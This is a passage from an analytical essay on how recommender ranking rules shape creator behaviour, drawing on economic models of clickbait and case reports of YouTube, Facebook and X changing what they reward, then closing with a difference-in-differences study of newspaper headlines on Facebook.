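If users foresee no harm and bait is also free, creators add it without limit and no equilibrium exists.

Several of the earlier conclusions change:

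- Users no longer break even at worst. They lose, and the less they foresee the more they lose.
- Engagement ranking still does worse than random recommendation, and now does so even when *a* is zero, where the original model has a tie.
- Quality and bait rise together only as long as users foresee some of the harm. If they foresee none, creators have no need to offer quality in compensation, and they stop making it.
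- Making bait expensive looks much better. When users foresee half the harm, a cost of 0.5 halves the quality they consume but also halves their loss. The case for making the ranking rule easy to game becomes a good deal weaker.
- Engagement ranking can't produce less engagement than quality ranking if nobody refuses bait. That result depended on intolerant users finding nothing they would accept. In the last row, engagement is 1.33, twice what quality ranking would bring.

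In the model, both the benefit to users and the commercial reason for platforms to stop ranking by engagement depend on users being able to protect themselves. If users can't, which is also when they suffer most, platforms lose that reason.

Users may still learn from experience. In a version of the model for YouTube, Immorlica and colleagues assume that a user quits the platform when her utility becomes negative. Every creator then loses her as a viewer, including those whose videos she liked. A creator who adds bait gets all the extra reach but bears only a small part of the lost goodwill, so the threat of quitting probably restrains individual creators much less than a refusal to click would.

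Some people foresee the harm and give in anyway. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to start on something and whose impulsive side decides when to stop. For example, a person may want calm music while working, but use a service that earns more the longer she listens. Suppose she listens to ten songs on average once she starts livelier music, and four once she starts calm music. If she always accepts calm music, the service earns more by offering it only when she turns down livelier music more than 60% of the time, so she has to resist temptation repeatedly to retrain the algorithm.

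A platform can also measure what happens after the click. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study creators whose items have a fixed value, μ, which users discover only after clicking. Each creator chooses a click rate, *s*, by making the description more or less enticing. The platform wants clicks but dislikes exaggeration, so its payoff might be

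$$s\mu - 5(s-\mu)^2.$$

A platform can get clickbait even if it knows everything about every item. For an item worth 0.8, the platform's payoff is highest, at about 0.67, when the click rate is 0.88. But if the platform always recommends the most valuable item, that item's creator loses nothing by exaggerating and pushes the click rate to 1, which lowers the payoff to 0.60. Ranking by the platform's payoff instead doesn't help if the next-best item is worth 0.7, because that item's payoff is at most 0.51 and the platform still recommends the exaggerated one.

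Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule that learns click rates and values from experience, and stops recommending creators whose click rates are clearly out of line with the value of their items. They prove that in every equilibrium under this rule, creators stay close to the click rates the platform wants. The creators are still selfish, so in this model the improvement comes entirely from the algorithm. The rule works only if the platform measures something after the click that reflects real value. Watch time does this when an item's promise is false, but not when the item just takes a long time to fulfil it.

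### What creators know

The quality-and-bait model assumes that creators know exactly how much bait users will accept, but real creators have to estimate this limit from noisy statistics. If slightly too much bait loses the viewer and slightly too little only reduces engagement, an unsure creator should leave a margin below the estimated limit, and viewers benefit from that restraint. Testing titles, thumbnails and whole cuts of a video helps creators find the limit, so it may shrink the margin.

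It is also unclear whether creators who adjust step by step ever reach an equilibrium. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, simulated this with user preferences estimated from film ratings. In the simulation, creators divide their effort among features of content, such as themes, and earn more the better an item matches the users who see it. They switch one at a time, in random order, to whatever would then earn them the most.

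How often the simulated creators reached an equilibrium depended on the ranking rule. Under rules with a fair amount of randomness, they reached one in all 360 simulations. When the platform always showed each user the best match, they reached one in only 269 of the 360, and in the rest they were still changing when the simulation stopped. Real creators may well find it harder to settle, because they can't calculate the exact payoff of every option as the simulated ones could.

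Acharya and colleagues also prove that, in equilibrium, each creator concentrates on a single feature. In a simplified case where every user wants only one kind of content, creators split roughly in proportion to demand. If 60% of users want cooking and 40% want chess, about 60% of creators will make cooking videos. When recommendations are very random, all creators make the most popular kind instead. Less randomness brought more variety and made both creators and users better off.

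This favorable result for engagement ranking depends on defining a user's utility as her engagement, which rules out bait. The result still helps identify the cause of harm. Creators adapt to the ranking rule here as readily as they do in the quality-and-bait model, yet users benefit. The coupling between creators and ranking therefore does no damage by itself, and the harm arises when content can raise engagement without benefiting users.

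### Platforms that learn slowly

In the models so far, each creator makes one item, whereas real creators publish repeatedly and build up a record. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) models creators who make a new item in every round. The platform has to choose whom to recommend before it knows how good the new items are, so it relies on past performance. Creators care about future rounds, but less than about the present one.

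With standard learning methods, creators' effort shrinks towards zero. These methods give each new observation less and less influence, which makes sense when what they are learning doesn't change. But as a result, one excellent video barely changes a creator's future reach, while the creator bears its full cost immediately. For example, suppose effort *e* costs *e*², creators value each round at 90% of the one before, and the learning rate in round *n* is 1/√*n*. If the platform sees every item's quality after each round, the theorem limits effort to about 9/√*n*, which is 0.09 after 10,000 rounds and 0.009 after a million.

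The remedy is again a threat to permanently stop recommending anyone whose work falls below a minimum quality set by the platform. With ten creators and the same numbers, the platform can set the minimum just under 0.3. A creator loses about 0.09 by meeting it, which is what a one-in-ten chance of being recommended next round is worth today. If the minimum were any higher, creators would give up. With less competition, the platform can demand more. If it promised the whole audience to one creator for as long as she met her minimum, it could set that minimum at almost 0.95, because she would have much more to lose.

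Hu and colleagues don't expect real platforms to use these exact methods, and their remedy requires the platform to see the quality of every item, including those it didn't recommend. Creators in the model may put in little effort, but they can't use bait. On a platform that judged quality by engagement, creators could presumably use bait to meet the minimum.

Other models also assume that platforms can observe quality directly, including *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), which lists this among its limitations. Platforms often rely on trial audiences to judge quality instead. In the toy model of *After One-Click Video* (2026), a trial measures the cover and the first three seconds, so the more creators design for the trial, the less useful its result is for judging the rest of the video.

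In the model of Hu and colleagues, it is hard to blame poor content on the creators or the platform alone. The creators choose to make it, but the same creators make better content when the platform reacts to new items at a different speed. Comparing two rankings of existing items would miss this effect.

### Unwanted items that serve a purpose

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) describes a platform that shows people things they would rather not see, even though its creators use no bait. Creators want an audience, and the quality of their work is their ability multiplied by their effort. Viewers value quality only in their favourite category, and every item or advertisement uses up some of their attention. The platform earns money from advertisements, which viewers tolerate as long as the feed as a whole is worth their time.

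Showing an item to one more viewer motivates its creator to work harder, which improves it for everyone else who watches. The platform therefore recommends some items to viewers for whom they aren't worth the attention. The most able creators even reach people with no interest in their subject. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy.

Very small audiences are never worthwhile in this model, so creators below a certain ability get no audience, while those just above it get a substantial one. The paper calls this an attention cliff. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a creator's effort, and therefore her quality, equals the share of a category's viewers that she reaches. Each unit of quality is worth 1 to a viewer, and each viewer uses attention worth 0.2. With 10% of viewers, quality is 0.1 and the total benefit is 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 of attention used. With 40%,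 the benefit is 0.16, which exceeds the 0.08 of attention used.

The platform doesn't know how much each viewer values quality or how able each creator is. To get people to reveal this through their behaviour, it has to leave them some of the benefit, which makes subsidies more expensive. It therefore recommends fewer creators, those creators work less, and some niche categories may disappear. If advertising becomes more profitable, the platform rewards its most able creators more with money and less with unwanted exposure.

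This makes regret harder to use as a measure. A viewer may rightly feel that a video wasted her time, even though the videos she enjoys are better because other people sat through them. The algorithm is responsible for the unwanted videos, but showing them isn't necessarily exploitation. With full information, the platform would choose the same content as a planner who cared only about viewers, though it would then use advertisements to take back everything viewers gained.

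The argument depends on viewers having to give an item some attention before they can skip it. Chen and colleagues think this is reasonable for short texts and photos, which people have largely consumed by the time they can judge them. It is less convincing for a long video that a viewer can abandon after a few seconds. When viewers can skip more easily, an unwanted recommendation takes less of their attention and does less to motivate the creator.

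## Case reports of platforms changing what they reward

In experiments on users' feeds, creators remain adapted to the old ranking rule, and models only predict how they would adapt to a new one. When a platform changes its rule for everyone, creators have to respond. YouTube changed its ranking rule in 2012, and Facebook did so in 2018. X has repeatedly changed what it pays creators for, and in 2026 YouTube rewrote its list of content that can't earn money. No group of creators is known to have stayed under the old rule in any of these cases, so other events could explain some of what followed. Most accounts of the changes also come from people who had a product to defend or had lost traffic, which may have biased them.

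### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

YouTube said in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) that it had been choosing related and recommended videos by the number of clicks they received. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, described the consequences in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). His team had used machine learning to maximise clicks, and view counts rose sharply. But someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a knockout and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If she tried three such videos before finding the footage, YouTube counted four views, compared with one if she had found it on her first click.

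In *YouTube or boob tube?*, Fruzsina Eördögh traced the "reply girl" trend to Alejandra Gaitan, whose channel took off in July 2011. Each reply girl made between five and 15 videos a day, supposedly in response to popular ones. They copied all the tags of a popular video, which put their own in the list beside it, and used pictures of their cleavage to attract clicks. The reply girl MeganSpeaks started in August and had 36 million views by early 2012. When the gaming channel Yogscast rewrote its tags to complain about the practice, the reply girls copied the new tags too.

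Viewers gave these videos an unusually high share of dislikes, and one YouTuber described instantly regretting the click. Gaitan asked her critics why they watched if they didn't like her videos. Ranking by clicks relied on the same assumption, that people want whatever they click on. Eördögh points out that two of the best-known men on YouTube had already become famous partly through thumbnails of scantily clad women.

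In March 2012, YouTube made time watched the main basis for these recommendations, and it extended the change to search later that year. The reply girls may not have been the main reason, since Goodrow told WNYC Studios that the change was not just a reaction to them and that his team had been working on it since the year before. When the interviewer asked whether an algorithm could defeat cleavage, he answered that the users were defeating it by not watching the whole video. Viewers had presumably been leaving such videos early all along, but YouTube now gave this much more weight.

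Daily views fell by about 20% immediately. Goodrow recalled phone calls from creators who thought something had broken, including one who had quit his job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Creators can't have changed many videos in a day, so the fall mostly shows the effect of the new ranking on the same set of videos, as a feed experiment would. It doesn't show how many of the lost views were of clickbait, since a ranking that favours watch time may also reduce views of honest short videos.

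Reports conflict on whether total viewing time rose or fell. YouTube said it rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) reports that it fell, but seems to infer this from the drop in views. Softpedia gives the average time per video as 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 by May. More than two-fifths of that increase came before the March 2012 announcement, so the new rule can't account for all of it. Business Insider gives the average for the year before as one minute, probably by confusing it with the increase, which was about one minute.

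### How creators adapted to watch time

Within days of the new rule, Bounteous' *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change* (2012), dated 19 March, told creators that the number of seconds watched mattered, not the percentage. Creators could see only their own statistics, and they reached opposite conclusions about the rule. In August, YouTube reported that some had shortened their videos to raise the percentage watched, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. It told both groups that these changes might not work, because the system favoured videos that led to more viewing on the site as a whole, including whatever people watched next.

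Tubefilter's *WTF Is Watch Time?!* (2016) advised that average view duration mattered more than any other measure. MrBeast also names it as one of the three measures in his guide.

The change made videos much less valuable if people left after four seconds, but it rewarded anything that kept them watching, including things they didn't enjoy. The marketing news site PPC Land quoted a YouTube director named Beaupré describing a viewer who stays with a video for a payoff that never comes. In 2021, one of the engineers behind the recommendation system wrote on YouTube's blog that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

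YouTube asks viewers to rate some videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people fill in the surveys, so YouTube uses a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given. YouTube (2019) presented surveys, likes and dislikes as part of its response to misleading titles, which had frustrated viewers "a few years ago", so watch time alone had evidently not been enough.

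YouTube also began demoting sensational tabloid videos in 2015. According to the 2021 post, this raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. If that is right, a system designed to increase watch time had been promoting videos that reduced it. Perhaps the system was better at predicting whether viewers would finish a video than whether they would come back the next month. The result seems to come from a proper experiment, although YouTube doesn't explain how it made the comparison.

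### Facebook rewards comments and reshares

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would encourage interaction between friends and family over passive viewing of articles and videos. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. In a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz reported another motive, citing internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

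Facebook used a points system to measure what it called "meaningful social interactions".

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Facebook's scoring gave arguments the same points as friendly conversations. If every comment counted as significant and no share came with text, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same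 as 545,000 likes.

Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He said that junk science, disturbing news and gross images did well, while posts about self-care and animals struggled. He had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a team of Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaint in a memo and wrote that the company's approach had unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

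The strongest evidence that creators changed what they made comes from political parties. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team explicitly attributed this to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some in Europe said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

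This is close to what the coupling hypothesis predicts. The ranking rule changed, and people who depended on reach changed their output and named the rule as the reason. Facebook didn't pay these parties for popular posts, so reach alone must have been enough incentive. However, the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, given to Facebook while blaming Facebook's algorithm. A party that wanted to post more negative content anyway would also have had a reason to blame the algorithm.

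Some witnesses' accounts don't fit the timing of the algorithm change. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign, blamed the change for a decline in political videos that he first noticed in mid-2017, months before Zuckerberg's announcement. In Spain, a risk-protection company called Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. A political crisis of that size could have caused the increase under any ranking.

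### What outsiders could measure

Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) covers an analysis by NewsWhip, which tracks social media, of news stories on Facebook. In early 2019, engagement was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. Anger was the most common emotional reaction to political stories. Nieman Lab cautions that the same stories might have risen without the algorithm boosting them.

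The most-shared story of the year so far was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be in the Waco, Texas, area. Its headline included the words "In Our Area", and Nieman Lab suspects that many people elsewhere shared it because they thought it was about their own neighbourhood. If so, the newsroom may have accidentally written very effective bait, using a phrase that was accurate for its local readers.

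Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) describes another study, which compared posts by local branches of the two main American parties from January 2016 to August 2021. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen sharply on Facebook but not on Twitter. The researchers thought the ranking change might have doubled the shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democratic branches posted more. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, wrote that nobody could say what caused the shift without seeing the algorithm.

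Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the findings "implausible". It said that the 2018 change had reduced the amount of public content, including posts by parties, and that the trends coincided with a divisive election cycle. But a ranking change can reduce the number of party posts people see and still favour the angrier ones among those that remain. The comparison with Twitter weakens the election explanation, since parties on both platforms faced the same elections. However, the two platforms have different users, and the shift appeared months after the announcement. The study also measured reactions to posts, which can change even if the parties keep writing the same things.

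### Facebook's response

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. His answer is reasonable, but it responds to a broader accusation than the one in the documents, which concerned how parties and publishers wrote their posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that narrower point. He said people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team working to limit this.

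Data scientists on that team focused on a part of the rule that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. In early tests on civic and health information, reducing this boost helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the same measure that had caused the complaints. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, a step towards its broader reduction of political content in 2022.

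The Columbia Journalism Review noted at the time that the Journal had not said how it got the documents. Engadget later identified Frances Haugen, a Facebook whistleblower, as the source of documents about the change. The published material is a selection, since many of the memos came from staff whose job was to find problems, and reporters then chose what to quote. It does include some good news for Facebook. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments. But in a company survey that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

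### X pays for replies, then for views

X began sharing revenue with creators in 2023. Until January 2026, replies and other kinds of engagement counted towards their earnings, according to PPC Land (2026).

Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* (2026) describes how people learned to make money from the scheme. The site produces its articles with AI and human editors, and this one gives no source for several of its figures. It puts the rate at about $8.50 per million impressions from verified users, so earning $300 would take about 35 million such impressions. Creators found that the quickest way to get a reaction was to provoke people, for instance with a deliberately controversial opinion about marriage or tribalism.

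Others sold what they had learned. Courses costing as little as ₦3,000 (roughly $2) taught people to form groups whose members replied to each other's posts, to post more than 100 stolen videos or copied news items a day, and to label every post as urgent. The YouTube experts Bishop studied spread techniques in a similar way, but these courses were cheap enough for almost anyone, and what they taught was closer to fraud than to persuasion. Unlike an angry reply to a post about marriage, which reflects a reader's real reaction, a reply from a member of a paid group reflects nothing about the audience.

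On 16 January 2026, X more than doubled the pool of money for paying creators and announced it would pay only for views by Premium subscribers in their Home feed. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said about half of all reply spam had come from people in Telegram groups who were gaming the payments. He said only "bangers" that reached the timeline would earn money from then on.

This change removed the direct payment for replies, but creators still had a reason to provoke them. Creators now earned money from views in the Home feed, and the ranking rule that determined those views still rewarded predicted replies. An angry argument could therefore still earn a creator money by bringing the post more reach. The groups would have found it harder to earn money, unless their replies also led the ranking algorithm to show their posts to more people.

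According to Techpoint Africa, X's AI system, Grok, flagged nearly 80% of Nigerian creators for manipulation in February, and X froze payments to many who expected hundreds of dollars. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that that many were cheating, because nobody has published how often Grok was wrong. In March, Elon Musk paused a plan to base payments on a creator's local audience. Social Media Today describes what seems to be the same plan as an attempt to stop paying people for posts about other countries' politics, and says Musk dropped it after some of his favourite users complained.

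In April, Bier said X had "reduced to 60%" the payments to all accounts that mostly repost other people's material, and would cut another 20% in the next payment cycle. Techpoint Africa reports the first cut as 60%, but Bier's wording implies a 40% cut. Bier also promised a permanent deduction for "habitual bait posters" who put the word "BREAKING" on every post.

Bier added that X would never limit anyone's reach, so these posts could still fill people's feeds. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that X was punishing what its own scheme had encouraged. To qualify for payment, a creator needed at least 5 million impressions in three months and 2,000 active followers with paid subscriptions, and sensational posts are an obvious way to reach those numbers. X had not publicly defined clickbait or said whether creators could appeal. If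 X largely checks for the word "BREAKING", creators can avoid the penalty by writing "JUST IN" instead.

### YouTube lists what cannot earn money

In July 2026, YouTube published new guidance on which channels can earn money through its Partner Program, which shares advertising and subscription revenue with creators. The guidance excludes three kinds of content: generic or repetitive videos, many of them mass-produced with AI; "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos; and AI characters that pose as experts on subjects such as health. YouTube counts videos as off-putting if they rely heavily on "emotionally manipulative formulas" or aim to shock people only to get views. One example is a series that repeatedly shows animals in exaggerated distress. According to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026), the guidance covers staged rescues,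 and channels built on them can lose their income whether or not they use AI.

YouTube says it has changed only how it explains its policy. A spokesperson quoted in Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) said the policy was not new. Net Influencer reports that Matt Halprin, the company's head of trust and safety, told creators that the old label, "inauthentic content", had not been very useful to them.

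The published text did change, however. In June, YouTube's policy page prohibited "mass-produced or repetitive" content. By late August, the same sentence also prohibited generic and manipulative content. The June page already said that videos should be made for viewers' enjoyment or education and not just to get views, so reviewers may have been acting against manipulative channels before the change. But a creator reading the June page would not have learned that a series of videos showing frightened puppies could cost her the channel's income.

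In TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), Halprin explains the rule by pointing to what viewers say they want. He says they find such videos off-putting and may not come back to the channel, or even to YouTube. This agrees with the company's claim that demoting tabloid videos increased watch time. The risk of losing viewers gives YouTube a stronger commercial reason to act against bait that drives people away than against bait that keeps them coming back.

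Creators have several ways around the rule. It applies to channels that rely heavily on manipulation, so one staged rescue among many ordinary videos may go unpunished. Reviewers can't watch everything, and may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and those that account for most of its watch time. The page also says that videos with "a cohesive storyline" can earn money if they don't depend solely on shock, so someone who makes fake rescue videos could respond by adding more of a story. The guidance is about whether creators can earn money, and it doesn't say that YouTube will stop recommending their videos.

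### A view from the first frame

The second change of 2026 was to the public view count. Since 24 August, YouTube has counted a view as soon as playback starts, even if the video starts by itself because someone rests the cursor on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). YouTube keeps the old count under the name "engaged views". It says that its recommendations and its rules for paying creators have not changed.

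YouTube said it made the change because creators found it confusing to have different counts for different formats, according to PPC Land (2026). It had applied the same rule to Shorts since 31 March 2025. Some creators then saw their view counts jump, but most saw little or no effect on their earnings, according to Digiday's *YouTube Shorts view count update wins over brands*.

Tom May reports in Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* that creators are furious because they think the change will reward low-quality AI videos. If YouTube's account is accurate, the change won't bring such videos more reach or advertising income, but they could earn more from sponsors. In an invented example, a sponsor pays $20 per thousand views, and a video that would have shown 100,000 views under the old rule now shows 150,000. The sponsor's price rises from $2,000 to $3,000 for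 the same amount of viewing. Sponsors can avoid this by asking for engaged views, but PPC Land found that YouTube's help pages contradict each other on whether that figure still differs from the view count for long videos.

This change may be unusually informative because it affects a visible number but not the ranking rule or YouTube's payments. If creators start making thumbnails and openings that get a moment of accidental playback, they will be responding to sponsors or to the number itself.

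### How quickly exploits appeared, and where they went

| Rule | Start | Earliest dated evidence of creators exploiting it | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: clicks | Before 2012 | July 2011 | March 2012 |
| YouTube: watch time | March 2012 | August 2012 | 2015, against tabloid videos |
| Facebook: meaningful interactions | January 2018 | Autumn 2018 | Spring 2020, for civic and health posts |
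| X: pay for engagement | 2023 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| X: pay for Home views | January 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |

The dates in the third column show when somebody described the exploit, except for July 2011, which is when Gaitan's channel took off. Creators may well have found the exploits earlier. They almost certainly did with the first rule for X, since people had already organised groups and sold courses before Bier mentioned them. The posts marked "BREAKING" may also have been common before January 2026. Even so, reports appeared less than a year after YouTube's switch to watch time, and less than a year after Facebook's change. Facebook took much longer to respond than its publishers had taken to adapt, partly because a fix risked lowering the measure it was trying to raise.

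The fixes worked best against tactics that produced the measured behaviour and little else. Once watch time counted, a click that lasted four seconds brought little benefit, and once X stopped paying for replies, members of a Telegram group could no longer earn money by answering each other. Tactics that held people's attention survived in some form. Creators could still delay a video's payoff, and provocative posts could still reach the Home feed. Misleading thumbnails also persisted, as the billions of views in Naveed and colleagues' collection show.

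The effect of a change also depends on whether the platform alters reach or pay. Cutting payments affects only creators who post for money, and they may be the easiest to discourage. It would not have affected the Spanish parties, which wanted votes. Changing the ranking rule affects everyone who wants an audience, but it takes reach away from honest creators too. After Facebook's 2018 change, ABC News lost 12% of its traffic and Topix, a site known for its local community forums, lost 53%.

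To estimate how much of the Polish party's shift was due to Facebook, one would need to compare it with similar parties that cared little about Facebook but faced the same opponents and elections. If they also went from half negative to 80% negative, the algorithm was not the main cause.

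## Natural experiments on what creators produce

A natural experiment can supply the comparison that the Polish case lacks. Something outside creators' control, such as a new rule, changes the rewards of some creators but not others, and researchers compare how the two groups' output changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that parties that relied on Facebook went from 50% negative posts to 80% after the 2018 change, while similar parties that hardly used it went from 40% to 55%. The second group's 15-point rise estimates how much of the first group's 30-point rise would have happened anyway. The remaining 15 points are the estimated effect of the 2018 change. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

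The estimate assumes that without the new rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups changed in parallel before the rule took effect, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate also assumes that nothing else affected only one group at the same time, and that the rule didn't affect the comparison group. If parties that ignored Facebook copied the tone of parties that used it, the calculation would subtract part of the rule's effect.

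### One article, two headlines

Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, uses the fact that newspapers often give an article different headlines in print and online. No recommender ranks the stories in a printed newspaper, so the print headline gives some idea of how editors would present the story without a recommender. As in Upworthy's tests, the article is the same under both headlines.

Shen collected 2.7 million online and 1.8 million print headlines from eleven American newspapers between April 2017 and December 2024. Shen treated articles as the same if their first 300 characters matched, then linked the articles to the newspapers' Facebook posts, which usually resemble the online headlines.

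Shen measured slant by comparing the phrases in a headline with speeches in Congress. A phrase has a negative weight if Democrats use it more than Republicans and a positive weight if Republicans use it more, and a headline's score is the average of its phrases' weights. A language model trained on tweets rated sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

On average, online headlines were more negative than print headlines and leaned further left. *The Wall Street Journal* was the exception on slant, with online headlines that were more conservative than its print ones.

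One of Shen's examples shows how crude the slant score can be. *The New York Times* ran an article online as "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scores −7.17, and in print as "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", which scores 0. The online headline probably gets its score from the law's full name, which Democrats use more often, though many readers would find "dismantling" more slanted than "repeal".

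Errors like this may average out over many headlines, but most pairs of headlines contribute nothing to the average. Shen scored 405,712 pairs in which the two headlines were worded differently, and in about 90% of them both headlines had the same slant score, nearly always zero. Where only one headline in a pair had any slant, it was the online one in 22,562 cases and the print one in 6,575. Partisan phrases are therefore more common online, but Facebook may not be the reason. Print headlines have to fit the page, so editors may drop words such as "Affordable". Newspapers have also hired specialists to make headlines easier to find through search engines, which is a reason to include a law's full name.

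### What happened in July 2022

To isolate Facebook's influence, Shen studied what happened when Meta announced a change on 19 July 2022. In an update to its post *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), Meta reported that its tests had ended and that Facebook now gave less weight to comments and shares when ranking political content worldwide.

Shen analysed 3,202 Facebook posts from the three weeks before and after that date. The outcome was how far a post's slant was from the print headline's, in either direction. Shen treated stories with more slant in print as more political, and therefore more exposed to the change, and used the less slanted ones for comparison.

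Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in print was associated with a 0.71-point larger gap between post and print. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.41 points larger, a fall of 43%. Using two weeks on either side of the announcement gives almost the same result, while using four weeks gives a fall of 31%. The corresponding estimate for sentiment was close to zero.

Several checks support the view that newspapers were reacting to the platform. The newspapers posted as often as before, and readers who saw a post were about as likely to comment or share, but average views per post fell by 27%, from about 100,000. Shen found no significant effect when running the same analysis on randomly chosen dates. However, the margins of error come from only eleven newspapers, and the usual method tends to make them too narrow with so few groups.

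### Closer to print, but not clearly less slanted

Shen concludes that newspapers moderated their framing on Facebook. Another result in the same draft makes this doubtful.

| For each extra point of slant in print | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gap between post and print headline | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Extra slant in the post itself, in either direction | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Before the announcement, the Facebook post for a story whose print headline had a slant of 3 had about 1 point more slant than the post for a story with a neutral print headline. Afterwards, it had about 1.9 points more. So the gap between the post and the print headline narrowed because posts about such stories kept more of the print headline's slant. The regression removes any change common to all stories, so it can't show whether posts about neutral stories became less slanted in the same weeks.

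The choice of comparison group makes this worse. Shen's measure counts the article about repealing the Affordable Care Act as not political because its print headline scored zero. The theory is about stories like that one, where the online headline adds slant to a neutral print headline, yet Shen uses them as the unaffected group. The result is better evidence that newspapers quickly changed how they worded some posts than that they made their posts less partisan.

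### An announcement in a crowded week

The announcement also doesn't mark a clean switch from one ranking rule to another. Stepanov and Gupta record that Facebook began testing ways to show less political content in February 2021. Its August 2021 tests gave less weight to comments and shares, and it warned publishers that their traffic might suffer. It expanded the tests again in May 2022. Newspapers had therefore had almost a year's warning by the date Shen treats as the start.

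In between, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's board made a harsher change to Facebook in late 2021, deciding to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by Election Law Blog. Views of established publishers such as CNN and Fox News then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Meta had chosen a more gradual approach by the summer of 2022. Political news may therefore have been recovering some of its reach just as Facebook announced that it would reduce that reach.

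Two days after the announcement, Facebook redesigned its app, a change that Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook refreshes its app in an attempt to encourage new content discovery* (2022) reported on 21 July. Meta's *Introducing Home and Feeds on Facebook* (2022) explains that the first screen, now called Home, would recommend new content, and recent posts from friends and pages moved to a separate tab. The redesign could account for much of the 27% drop in views. CJR's *Will Facebook changes leave news media out in the cold?* (2022) adds that Meta was moving resources away from its News tab, for which it had paid *The New York Times* more than $20 million a year.

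Shen's method removes any effect that the redesign had equally on all stories. But a newspaper that expected less from Facebook might have stopped rewriting headlines for it on every subject. Its posts would then have moved closer to print, and the change would have shown up in slant mainly where the print headline was slanted. The sentiment result counts against this explanation, because less rewriting should also have narrowed the gap in sentiment between posts and print.

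Over a longer period, newspapers and other outlets seem to have changed what they covered much less than Facebook changed what it showed. Shen's figures for 23 outlets and 11 political influencers imply that monthly views of their news posts fell by about 76% after May 2022, compared with the five years before. The number of news posts per month fell by only about 7%. News organisations can't switch to another subject as easily as they can reword a headline.

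### Emotional bait

The announcement applied only to political content. An alarming headline about a storm or a murder would have earned as much reach afterwards as before, so editors had no new reason to tone it down. The sentiment result therefore doesn't rule out a link between emotional headlines and the algorithm.

The test also didn't target political stories. When examining sentiment, Shen measured exposure by how emotional the print headline was instead of how slanted it was. The analysis therefore tests whether posts about emotional stories moved toward print more than posts about calmer ones did. They didn't, although the margin of error allows for a narrowing of up to about a fifth. A better test would measure whether the emotional gap narrowed for political stories in particular.

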